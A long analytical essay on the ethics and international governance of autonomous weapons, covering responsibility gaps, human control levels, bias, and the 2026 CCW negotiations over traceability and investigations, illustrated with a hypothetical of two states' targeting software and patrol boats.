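But fairness still matters when A decides where to send its next spare reviewer. Rechecking the 189 flags left in the hills would remove about 79 wrong ones, while rechecking the 110 left at the harbour would remove about 16. Sending the reviewer to the hills would save more people and narrow the gap. If A sent the reviewer to the harbour because the people there were friendlier to A, the objection from total harm would count against A too.

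### Who answers for the mistakes

If a different supervisor had handled each list, both would have caught the same share of errors, and the hill supervisor would have gone through three times as many flags. But if the strikes that followed had killed 20 civilians at the harbour and 99 in the hills, an inquiry that compared the deaths might wrongly conclude that the hill supervisor was five times as careless.

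"Killer Robots" (2007), an essay by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that it would be wrong to use weapons that really do choose their own targets, because nobody could fairly be blamed for the deaths they cause. Its premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits and could not have predicted each choice. The commander did not choose the target, and punishment would mean nothing to the machine. Philosophers call this problem the responsibility gap. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control fully but are not fit to bear the blame themselves.

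An obvious reply is that the commander is responsible for deciding to use the weapon. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which reports on a meeting of experts that included Sparrow, says that militaries presumably take this view of their existing autonomous weapons. The report says this partly settles legal responsibility, but it notes doubts about convicting a commander who did not know what the weapon would do.

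The strength of the reply depends on what people could have foreseen. A commander who knows that the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians cannot claim that these errors were unforeseeable. For SIPRI, too, a key question is whether people could reasonably have anticipated a bias. That leaves harms that nobody foresaw, such as those from a chain of reactions between two states' boats. Porter (2021) asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible for such harms in the doctoral thesis *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*.

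Some people would accept that nobody is at fault in such cases and have the state compensate the victims. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, think this is not enough, because compensation repairs a loss but cannot replace a criminal conviction, which condemns a wrong. They have a point about crimes, but some accidents involve no crime, and in those cases compensation with an honest explanation may be all that justice requires.

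Another way to close the gap is to settle responsibility in advance, which *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes doing through "advance control directives". These would be fair only if the people who accepted responsibility understood the weapon and were free to refuse. An officer who has to sign for software he cannot test merely serves as someone convenient to blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system may take the blame when it fails, even though that person had little control over what happened. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because taking the blame protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The National Academy of Engineering's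 *The Ethics of Automation* (2018) reports the same worry about self-driving cars. The person in the driver's seat is still responsible for a crash, even though no one could realistically keep paying attention on a boring road.

Strict responsibility is easier to defend when the person held responsible has authority over the conditions that could lead to failure. Naval officers might argue that command has always involved strict responsibility. A captain is responsible if the ship runs aground while he is asleep, and knowing this gives him a strong motive to run the ship well. But the captain also trained the watch, and could have woken earlier or ordered the ship to slow down. The hill supervisor chose neither the software nor the length of the list.

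A careless supervisor who approved all 585 flags without opening them could also use Elish's idea to blame the software. To tell careless supervisors from those blamed unfairly, an inquiry could give the same list and time limit to several careful supervisors. If they typically catch 80 per cent of the errors, a supervisor who caught 10 per cent would need to explain the difference. If the supervisor also caught 80 per cent, the inquiry should instead ask who gave one person 585 flags and who had seen the 5 per cent figure.

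### Unequal machines and riskless war

States usually expect something in return for restraint, which is reasonable for some obligations. If state B refuses to exchange test results, for instance, state A can fairly withhold its own. But the protection of civilians cannot depend on such a bargain, because the civilians are not the ones who broke it. State A may not lower its standards for protecting them even if state B uses its weapons carelessly.

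Equal rules can also suit rich states better than poor ones. Suppose a rule bans software that wrongly flags more than 1 per cent of civilians in any district. State A can afford the data and testing needed to comply, but the poorer state B perhaps cannot. B's diplomats could fairly complain that A had written a rule that only A could meet. Still, exempting B would put civilians at greater risk of being wrongly flagged, and sharing test facilities would be a better answer. By contrast, the legal duty to do "everything feasible" to check a target is stricter for rich states, because an army with drones overhead can check more than an army without them.

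In "The Paradox of Riskless Warfare" (2002), the American legal scholar Paul Kahn considers the extreme case of unequal technology, in which one side faces no risk. Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. In Kahn's view, they may kill each other because each threatens the other, so their right to kill is a right of self-defence that depends on shared risk. Every army tries to reduce the risk to its own side. But if one succeeds completely, the enemy's soldiers no longer threaten it, and it loses its usual justification for killing them. Kahn thinks such a war would look more like policing, and police may not use force on people merely for being enemy soldiers.

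The paradox is less troubling if soldiers may also defend other people. If B's troops were shelling a town, A could attack them to protect it, even if they posed no danger to A's drone operators. Commanders also have a duty to protect their own troops, so they cannot be obliged to endanger them just to make a fight more equal. The ICRC accepts that duty but points out that remote-controlled weapons also protect troops. The duty is therefore little reason to let machines choose targets, except perhaps where people are too slow, as in missile defence.

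Kahn's argument is more persuasive when the only thing under threat is a machine. If A's uncrewed boat kills sailors from B who attack it, A cannot say that it killed them to save its own crew. It would need another justification, such as that the boat was protecting a port or a convoy. When both sides send uncrewed boats, their sailors are equally safe, which preserves the reciprocity Kahn wanted, but the only people who can get hurt are the fishing crews nearby. A war can therefore be reciprocal between armed forces and still unfair to everyone else. The ICRC lists among the main ethical objections to autonomous weapons the concern that greater distance from the battlefield will increase existing asymmetries and make violence easier to use.

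### Dignity and due process

Some critics would object to an autonomous weapon even if it hurt fewer civilians and treated every group alike. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, said of the people such weapons target: "They become zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". He objected that the weapon applies force without anyone considering, at the time, whether there is an alternative.

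This argument concerns how a person dies, and the ICRC notes that it applies especially to combatants, whom the law allows the enemy to kill. A human who sees an enemy soldier may hold fire even when the law permits the shot, whereas an autonomous weapon will attack if the data match its target profile. In a later essay, Sparrow argued that even in war people must acknowledge the humanity of those they fight, and that an attack no human decided on fails to do so.

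Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that an artillery shell does not consider anybody's humanity either, and that people would probably rather survive than be killed by a human. The second argument is strong if autonomous weapons kill fewer civilians, but the ICRC found that this claim remained contentious without supporting evidence. The comparison with shells shows that dignity cannot require a human decision at the moment of impact. But a gunner at least has a particular target or place in mind, so the comparison does not justify an army letting a weapon search for hours for people to kill.

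The philosopher Peter Asaro argues from due process that people and states have a duty not to leave killing to an automated process, and that a person must judge in each case that the killing is legitimate. A court may not send someone to prison unless a person has considered the evidence and can explain the decision, and Asaro argues that killing is a graver act.

This model fits war badly in one respect, because a uniformed soldier is a lawful target by status alone and gets no hearing. Asaro's analogy works much better in the two districts, where nobody wears a uniform and the software infers from phone calls and journeys that a particular person is a fighter. This inference is a judgement about the person's conduct, and the person can neither see the evidence nor answer it. Nobody can hold a trial in the middle of a battle, but before a supervisor approves an attack, A could at least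 require them to state what the person did beyond matching a pattern.

Neither argument gives much reason to object to a gun that shoots down missiles. The ICRC accordingly suggested in 2018 that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might also limit those that target objects, depending on the danger to anyone inside or nearby.

### Limits before launch and control during the attack

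Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude from arguments like these that no single kind of human control suits every weapon. They want control to do several jobs at once. People must be able to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, there must be someone who can fairly face trial for a crime, and decisions about life and death must come from a moral agent. To compare weapons, they adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

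1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
5. Software selects and attacks with no human involvement after launch.

The proposal would allow only levels 1 and 2 by default. States could agree on rules that make exceptions for particular weapons and uses, based on the task, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities. For example, level 4 might be acceptable for a purely defensive system that fires only at objects in predictable surroundings. A weapon that can loiter, learn or operate in a swarm would generally need more human control. The proposal rules out level 5 unless the time and area are so limited that the attack clearly carries out a person's decision.

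State A's patrol boats operated at level 4 in waters where fishing crews worked. The boats might count as defensive, but their surroundings were not predictable enough, so this scheme would require a person to select the target. State A would object that eight seconds is too short for that. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that, if so, the boats should not be deployed there with that authority to fire.

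Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks demands for human control are often excessive. Wood (2026) argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that requiring direct control of every attack is effectively a ban on autonomous weapons, and that it would also outlaw missile defences that hardly anyone opposes. A grenade cannot detect who is in a room, so a soldier has to decide before throwing it whether its use there is acceptable. Wood wants commanders to make the same kind of decision before using autonomous weapons. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out.

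Wood's argument rests on the idea that a machine can extend a person's will. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature of the room, even though the thermostat does the adjusting. If the room is too cold for a sick visitor, the person who set it has been thoughtless but has not lost control. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is criminally negligent but still controls the gun. Wood contrasts such "will-extending" systems with "will-offloading" ones.

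*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the language of control with that of command, and argues that requiring an operator to always be able to intervene is in tension with the benefits of autonomy.

Wood argues convincingly that control can begin, and sometimes end, before launch, but his case depends on some large assumptions. He takes for granted that users act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. He also says that a weapon without ordinary cameras cannot discriminate by race. Such a weapon could not see skin colour, but SIPRI's work on proxies suggests that it could still treat groups differently. For example, a radar that often mistakes wooden boats for patrol craft will endanger whichever community sails them.

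For autonomous weapons, Bruun and Bo agree with Wood that people must control bias before activation, since users may be unable to check anything afterwards. They draw the stricter conclusion that such weapons should be used only where the decision does not depend on judging human behaviour, for instance against clearly identifiable military objects in places without civilians. That would rule out an autonomous weapon in both districts.

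Control before launch suits recurring errors, because testers can find them. A commander who reads the test results and keeps the software out of the hills prevents all 495 wrong flags, whereas even a good supervisor leaves 99 uncorrected. But A must then find the 90 fighters there some other way. Unpredicted changes, such as a family taking shelter in a building after launch, call for control during the attack. A weapon that stays active for minutes in an empty area may not need that control. The longer the weapon operates and the closer it comes to people, the less a commander can rely on earlier judgement.

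### When good principles conflict

Defence ministries have tried to turn these concerns into lists of principles. Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues proposed five, which HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a paper from a German sensor maker and a research institute, summarises:

- AI should serve a justified purpose, and people should be able to override it
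- the systems, and the procedures around them, should be just and transparent
- humans should bear the moral responsibility for what happens
- people should keep control that is meaningful in the situation
- the technology should be reliable

The second principle puts justice and transparency together because audits and traceable records help people find wrongdoing and establish who was responsible. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB give an example in which an explanation to the supervisor leads directly to fairer treatment of a fishing crew. Software on a submarine cannot classify a fishing boat as military or civilian. A heatmap shows the operator that the boat's harpoon has pushed the classification towards "military", so the operator can discount the harpoon.

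A system can be transparent and still unjust. For example, A could show every supervisor and journalist the 5 per cent error rate in the hills without doing anything to reduce it. Transparency and fairness can also conflict. If A improved the software by gathering records on hill families, outside auditors would want to see those records, and each new reader would intrude further on the families.

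Taddeo is also an author of a paper that takes up this kind of difficulty. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024), in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, compare ethical principles to those of a constitution. They are so general that they conflict in particular cases, and the principles themselves cannot determine which should prevail. The paper identifies five areas where officials make moral choices when they write practical guidance, often without acknowledging it:

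- which model of the system's life cycle to use
- whom to consult
- what accountability should achieve
- what auditors must check
- how to make the system transparent and traceable

Each of these could change the outcome in the two districts. If A consulted only its own officers, nobody would speak for the hill families. If auditors checked only whether supervisors rejected 80 per cent of wrong flags, both districts would pass. Blanchard and colleagues warn that purely numerical measures tend to produce superficial compliance, as this audit would.

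They also criticise guidance from the US Department of Defense for leaving difficult ethical decisions to practitioners who may lack the expertise to make them. A code of ethics may not help these practitioners much. In a study the paper cites, software developers and students who had read one gave survey answers that did not differ to a statistically significant degree from those of participants who had not. The hill supervisor would be in the same position if A's guidance were only to be fair and accurate. A's ministers and generals should decide how many civilians A is willing to endanger to find 90 fighters, and Taddeo's five principles do not settle that question. She and her colleagues wrote the principles for support work and for operations without physical force, such as cyber defence, and left combat to later papers.

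## What governments have agreed to and refused in writing

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In September 2026 all 128 parties to the convention adopted a report affirming that lawful use of these weapons requires human control and judgement. The report has less on openness than the draft delegations took into the final week. That draft called for weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but all four words were removed before the report was adopted.

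### Thirty days of talks

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, described its work to a preparatory meeting a week later (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The group met formally for 30 days over three years and worked from a "rolling text" that he rewrote as positions changed. It had to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty.

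Although the elements are not binding, the delegations argued over single verbs, partly because a later treaty could copy the wording. "Must" normally introduced an existing legal requirement and "should" a recommendation. Several delegations would not accept "shall", which they associated with treaties and new obligations.

Much of the argument from the last week of talks is recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of unofficial transcripts produced by speech-recognition software. However, the public record of the hardest bargaining is thin, because the chair, Robert in den Bosch, took the paragraphs on the definition of autonomous weapons and on human control into informal evening sessions. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted after the deal that the text was not yet public. UNODA,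 the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

### What changed between December and September

The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 shows what the group had provisionally accepted before its last year of talks. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, has listed the main things missing from the adopted report. Paragraph numbers are a poor guide to the changes because they shifted between drafts. The clause with the four words, for example, was 39(c) in the July draft, 40(c) in the chair's August suggestions and 39(c) again on 3 September.

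| Subject | December 2025 text | What became of it by the end of the September session |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Back in the July draft; the chair cut explainability on 3 September; the other three went before adoption |
| Ethics | Commanders to give ethical considerations "due regard" | Gone |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | References to design and development gone |
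| Manufacture and transfer | States shall refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully | The chair cut the paragraph on 3 September |
| Legal reviews | States should review weapons, and may exchange practices | Still there, with each state following its own legal obligations |
| Unintended bias and automation bias | States should prevent and mitigate both as much as possible | Both still there on 3 September, with the qualifier in dispute |
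| Investigation of incidents | States must have effective internal mechanisms | Still there on 3 September, in a shorter form |

Even the December text offered little to anyone outside the armed forces. Of the five audiences for information about a shot from State A's patrol boat, the supervisor and the chain of command would benefit most. The supervisor would get training and an understandable screen, and the chain of command would get an investigation. Other states might learn something about A's review methods if A chose to tell them, but the text promised nothing to the public or the wounded fishing crew.

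### Four words

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 12, No. 3* describes an earlier version of the rolling text that required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Russia wanted to delete the paragraph because these were not legal categories, and the United States also opposed it. The wording was later removed.

In September, Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of the words "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability". Before an attack, the delegate argued, somebody has to judge from the weapon's anticipated effects whether using it would be lawful. That judgement is possible only if the weapon's behaviour can be anticipated (predictability) and the weapon consistently behaves that way (reliability). After the attack, investigators need traceability and explainability to establish what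 happened and hold an individual to account.

The chair, in den Bosch, used much the same reasoning in an exchange with Turkey. The Turkish delegate wanted a softer verb in the paragraph on individual accountability, because the law has not settled who is responsible when a system selects and engages a target without human intervention. In den Bosch replied that this difficulty was exactly why the draft included terms such as traceability.

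The opponents had different complaints, and some were easier to meet than others. Turkey said that nobody could guarantee the behaviour of a learning system, and asked to put "adequately" before "predictable". Australia, Singapore and Japan also wanted a similar qualifier, and Pakistan would accept one. Russia said it did not know what the terms meant in practice, and the United Arab Emirates noted that the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition. A speaker from Nottingham University offered a one-sentence definition of each term. Traceability, for example, would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

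The United Kingdom was worried that delegates would misread "traceable". According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September, its delegate explained that engineers use the term for the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. It does not generally mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. Because the engineering meaning overlaps with explainability, the UK suggested that the text refer only to explainability.

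This distinction matters for assigning blame. If A's boat were traceable in the British sense, investigators could reconstruct how the software classified B's turn as an attack, but they would still need A's staff records to find out who gave one supervisor five boats to watch.

The next morning's revised draft cut "explainable" and kept "traceable", the reverse of what the UK had suggested. Chile, Peru and Austria regretted losing "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, the United States still preferred to delete the whole clause but was willing to work on it. Israel supported deletion because, it said, the standard set by "traceable" was unclear. Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru spoke against deletion. The Swiss delegate asked how anyone could comply with the law without being able to predict the effects of the system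 they wanted to use. In den Bosch put the clause aside for more work, and it was later dropped.

A day before the deletion, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security had argued that most of the substance was already elsewhere in the draft. In the speaker's view, predictability was implicit in a ban on weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate, reliability in the testing requirements, and explainability in the requirement that people understand the weapon. In den Bosch's later summary partly supports the point about explainability, since he described the adopted measures as resting on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons "can be understood".

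Traceability was the exception. Utrecht's speaker found it the least represented of the four and proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations saying that states should keep records such as operational logs. The chair's revision shortened that paragraph instead. A's navy could therefore train its supervisors and test its boats as the report recommends, and still erase each boat's log at the end of a patrol. Lawyers might answer that a navy needs records to investigate properly, but they would have to infer the duty to keep them.

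### The American explanation

The United States gave its reasons at length on 2 September. It objected that several paragraphs misstated international humanitarian law (IHL) or went beyond the scope of the convention and the group's mandate. On the paragraph containing the four words, the delegate said there should be no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, because IHL has no such norm. IHL requires attacks to respect distinction, proportionality and precautions, and in the American view the text should call for understanding only as a means to that end.

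The delegation proposed replacement wording under which states should, as appropriate, test autonomous weapons, including in simulations, and assess how reliably they identify, select and engage targets, so that people can use them in compliance with the rules on attack. This keeps the reference to reliability and gives it a clear purpose. But it covers only steps taken before an attack and would give investigators nothing to use afterwards.

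The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two researchers on a West Point blog, describes the longer history of these objections. In March 2026 the American delegation refused the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The delegation has consistently argued that existing law demands human judgement where it matters most, and that people remain responsible whatever the machine does. It also argues that a fixed standard would handicap forces whose adversaries accept no such limits. In its view, the right amount of human involvement varies, and a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less than a loitering munition over a city.

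The legal objection is a good one where the draft used "must". Diplomats who describe a good practice as an existing obligation misstate the law, and other governments may later quote the mistake. The objection is much weaker against the clause with the four words, which was only a recommendation. As the Swiss delegate said, a "should" paragraph could go beyond existing law if the measures were useful.

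The worry about adversaries may explain more. But keeping a log does not slow a boat down in a fight. The main military risk is that an enemy recovers the boat and reads the log, and encryption would reduce that risk. An American delegate said the terms would need "quite a bit more work", but delegations had been arguing about them since well before the July draft.

Human Rights Watch says that demands from Russia, the United States and other states weakened provisions that had wide support. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

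### Bias and the duty of precaution

Ukraine wanted the two paragraphs on bias to state obligations. Its delegate reasoned that the law requires precautions in attack and defence, which states "must" take, and that reducing bias is one of them. This is close to the view of Bruun and Bo, who base the same obligation on the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. Ukraine's position carries some weight because the country is at war and its own forces would have to comply. If Ukraine is right, an army that knows its software wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians in the hills and does nothing about it is already breaking the law.

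The United States did not see how these paragraphs, as drafted, related to IHL or to the use of the weapons. It proposed that they cover only bias that may increase the risk of a weapon engaging civilians or civilian objects. This narrower wording would still cover the wrong flags in the hills, and it would help engineers see which errors matter most.

The American delegate also called automation bias a challenge for personnel and wanted to group it with training and accountability, a change the UK thought helpful. But this grouping could make it easier for an inquiry to treat over-trust as the supervisor's personal failing, when the cause may be a commander who allowed 19 seconds for each decision.

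Delegates spent part of the next afternoon debating "as feasible", which had replaced "as much as possible" in the revised draft. The UK, Switzerland and Belgium preferred the old wording or something close to it. Norway's delegate could not see what "feasible" added, since "should" already made the paragraph an encouragement. The United States disliked both qualifiers, the UK agreed to do without one, and the chair removed the qualifier for the time being. Ukraine's approach would probably have brought feasibility back, because the law on precautions requires only feasible precautions. A firm duty to do what is feasible would still have been stronger than an unqualified recommendation.

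The December text has larger gaps than its choice of qualifier. It does not call for test results to be broken down by group, so an army could reduce its overall error rate and still leave people in the hills with five times the risk of those at the harbour. It also applies only to autonomous weapons, which excludes A's software in the two districts because that software nominates people for a supervisor to review.

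A state cannot avoid the definition simply by describing its weapon differently. On the last day, In den Bosch put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A's boats would be covered even if A had bought them for search and rescue and armed them later.

### Each state investigates itself

The December paragraph on investigating incidents called for "internal" mechanisms, a word that reassured some delegations. Pakistan's delegate called it the operative word because it leaves each state free to decide what kind of body investigates and how.

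Russia still objected to the paragraph, calling it an attempt to interfere in the internal affairs of states, and asked for its removal. The United States said the draft presented a good practice as an obligation and wanted "should" instead of "must". Turkey would accept "must" if the mechanisms only had to be "appropriate". Ukraine, by contrast, considered the duty part of customary law and said it did not lie exclusively within a state's internal jurisdiction. Peru was willing to drop "internal" and ask only for effective mechanisms, which would have allowed a joint or international inquiry.

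The chair revised the text in the objectors' favour. His August wording specified that a state's mechanisms concern its own use of autonomous weapons, not incidents involving other states' weapons. In the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he says that the paragraph now contains only the essentials, without dictating or interfering in internal matters.

This arrangement works reasonably well when one state's weapon hits the wrong target, but badly for the encounter between the patrol boats, because A and B would each examine only their own boat and have half of the evidence. To establish whether B's boat turned because its software was reacting to A's, investigators would need both logs on the same clock. The December text doesn't prevent a joint inquiry, but A and B would have to arrange it themselves, probably while accusing each other of an attack.

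### Legal reviews and what states will share

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This legal review ideally takes place before the weapon enters service.

Neither Turkey nor the United States has joined the protocol. Turkey objected to using the protocol's language in a text for all states, and the chair's solution was for each state to act in accordance with its own obligations. On the last day, according to the UN transcript, Turkey accepted the paragraph on that understanding, but added that this did not mean it regarded such rules as binding on states outside the treaty.

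The UK most valued the paragraph's encouragement to exchange review practices, which it thought could build international confidence in the standards that reviewers apply. The United Arab Emirates stressed that the exchange had to stay voluntary. Both were referring to how lawyers conduct a review and which tests they ask for. B might learn from such an exchange that A's lawyers test how the boats respond to sudden turns, but not that they doubted the result.

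Turkey put a firmer limit on record, saying that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. The exchange clause had never included a request for any of these, so Turkey seems to have been guarding against later negotiators asking for them. It had earlier opposed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because of its implications for procurement and industrial policy, and it probably made this statement for the same reason.

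States disagree about when to review a weapon again after its software changes. Under the December text, they should review any modification that has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Russia considered this redundant. The United States would not accept it and suggested reviewing only modifications that could make the weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change the circumstances in which its use is lawful. Brazil, which called the paragraph absolutely central, thought the American wording might offer a way forward.

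Suppose A lowers its firing threshold from 90 to 70, and its boats become ten times as likely to fire on a harmless vessel. The December wording clearly calls for a new review. The American wording probably does too, because the boats may no longer be lawful in some crowded waters where they were lawful at the old setting. But if A lowered the threshold by one point a week for 20 weeks, its lawyers could argue under either wording that no single change was big enough to need a review, since neither requires them to add the changes up.

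### Ethics, and shots fired outside a war

The December text included the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations" in the same sentence as the human assessment of legal obligations. Removing the phrase changes little in practice, since it set no standard and did not specify whose ethics counted. But it did let delegates object on grounds of dignity or unequal risk without first turning the objection into a claim about existing law. The December text also repeats an older formula that keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience".

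A second narrowing may matter more. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report refers only to IHL, whereas earlier drafts referred to international law in general. In den Bosch's own summary refers to international law applicable in armed conflict, which is a little broader. On either description, the text is much less useful outside armed conflict, and there may have been no armed conflict when A's boat fired.

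The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that police forces could come to use autonomous weapons that target people, although human rights law allows such force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC wanted to ban these weapons and to restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It noted that the December text had contained such a restriction and that the July draft did not.

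### The November conference and the votes in New York

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, a majority of its members, but the convention works by consensus. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve anything. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It called human control an important element in complying with IHL but said states should decide its specific forms and methods, terms a government could accept without changing anything it does.

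The outcome of the Review Conference, which Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) listed for 16 to 20 November, fell between these positions. The conference gave the experts the two-year drafting mandate that JURIST reported but left the instrument's legal status open. The mandate is a gain for supporters of a treaty, but opponents can still block both the text and its legal status. Two years is also a long time given how fast militaries are adopting these weapons.

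The parties also disputed when observers may speak. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, explains that the observers include states outside the convention, international organisations and civil society groups. In September, a university proposed keeping operational logs, and the definitions that Russia said it needed also came from a university. Observers could make such proposals in the formal sessions, but the evening consultations were for the parties. Observers who can speak only after the delegations have settled a paragraph can do little to change it.

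The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single country can block a resolution there. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it joined Russia in voting against the next one, resolution 80/57, which passed by 164 votes to 6. In that resolution the Assembly reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, and recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

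General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states either, but they are useful as evidence because each government has to vote in public, whereas a consensus text in Geneva can hide how reluctantly some of its supporters accepted it. The United States changed its vote between 2024 and 2025, even though it still took part in the Geneva talks and joined the consensus there in 2026.

### What governments ask of their own forces

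Several governments that argued about these words in Geneva had already adopted similar ones for themselves. In February 2020, the US Department of Defense published five principles stating that artificial intelligence should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means taking deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.

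NATO's six principles, from 2021, include bias mitigation, reliability, and "explainability and traceability". The United States has therefore accepted, at home or through NATO, three of the four words it wanted removed from the CCW text, all except predictability. Under the British principles of 2022, the relevant people should be able to understand the systems, and those responsible should work actively against unintended bias and harm.

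More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It covers legal reviews, unintended bias, training and testing. Again, only the state's own defence personnel must be able to audit a system. But endorsing states also agree to release appropriate information about how they are carrying out the declaration, which goes further than the December text.

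A government that requires traceability of its own engineers may resist a recommendation that everyone else do the same, most likely because it wants to control how the term is interpreted. The Pentagon decides what "traceable" means in its own principles and can change those principles when it likes. If the word appeared in an agreed international text, one state's diplomats could cite it after a shooting and ask another state for the log.

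None of these documents is a treaty, so whether they are "in force" depends on whether governments still apply them:

- **United States:** The 2020 principles still have a foothold in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, because its 2023 version requires weapons that use AI to be consistent with them. The Lieber Institute article, from May 2026, treats the directive as the foundation of American policy.
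- **NATO:** The alliance reaffirmed its principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024.
- **United Kingdom:** The Ministry of Defence built its principles into a compulsory internal directive, also in 2024.
- **Political Declaration:** It has no expiry date and nobody to enforce it, so its effect depends on what each endorsing government chooses to do.

Internal policy can matter a good deal in practice. The Lieber Institute article describes how the Pentagon resisted contract terms from the AI company Anthropic that would have restricted fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, because it wanted to use the technology for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon's later agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control. Safeguards that depend on a department's own policy can weaken if the department changes that policy.

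### What the texts say about conduct

Texts like these are good evidence of what governments think they should be seen to support. In September 2026 no party to the convention, including Russia and the United States, blocked a report that calls for human control and judgement. A government that openly gave up such control would have to explain why it had joined the consensus.

The refusals are also informative, but harder to interpret. A delegation may resist the word "traceable" because it expects rivals to demand its logs, or because its lawyers distrust any word without a settled meaning. In a recorded session, delegates will usually give the legal reason, even if they also expect demands for their logs.

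Written commitments do not show what armed forces actually do. The December text had no system of reports to other states, no inspections and no penalties, and a navy could not determine from the phrase "human judgement and control" whether eight seconds is long enough to veto a shot. Binding rules do not guarantee compliance either. Ukraine's delegate observed that some parties to Additional Protocol I have no procedure for the weapons reviews it requires, while some states outside it review their weapons effectively. The United States, which is outside the protocol, requires legal reviews under its own directives. B therefore could not tell from the treaties A has signed whether anyone had reviewed the software on A's boats. B would have to ask to see the review, and A could refuse.

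## What surveys show the public expects

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite opinion polls, partly because of the Martens clause in the law of war. The clause dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and protects people in cases that no treaty covers. The phrase "dictates of public conscience" in the December 2025 draft from Geneva comes from this clause. Campaigners argue that if the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill appals most people, the clause already counts against such weapons, whatever the diplomats in Geneva decide.

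Public opinion also has some moral weight, because a government that uses force in its citizens' name has reason to find out what they would accept. The ICRC adds that the fear of losing human control over killing raises questions about people's values as well as legal compliance. But a majority can be wrong or selfish. Voters in State A, for example, might be content for A's patrol boats to put foreign fishing crews at risk.

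### Can a poll measure the public conscience?

After Human Rights Watch invoked the Martens clause in 2012, the political scientist Charli Carpenter checked whether the public objected to autonomous weapons. In her 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans, reported in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, 55 per cent opposed them, including nearly 40 per cent who were strongly opposed. When Carpenter asked people to explain their answers in their own words, most supporters said they wanted to protect their own side's forces, while opponents tended to cite moral principles.

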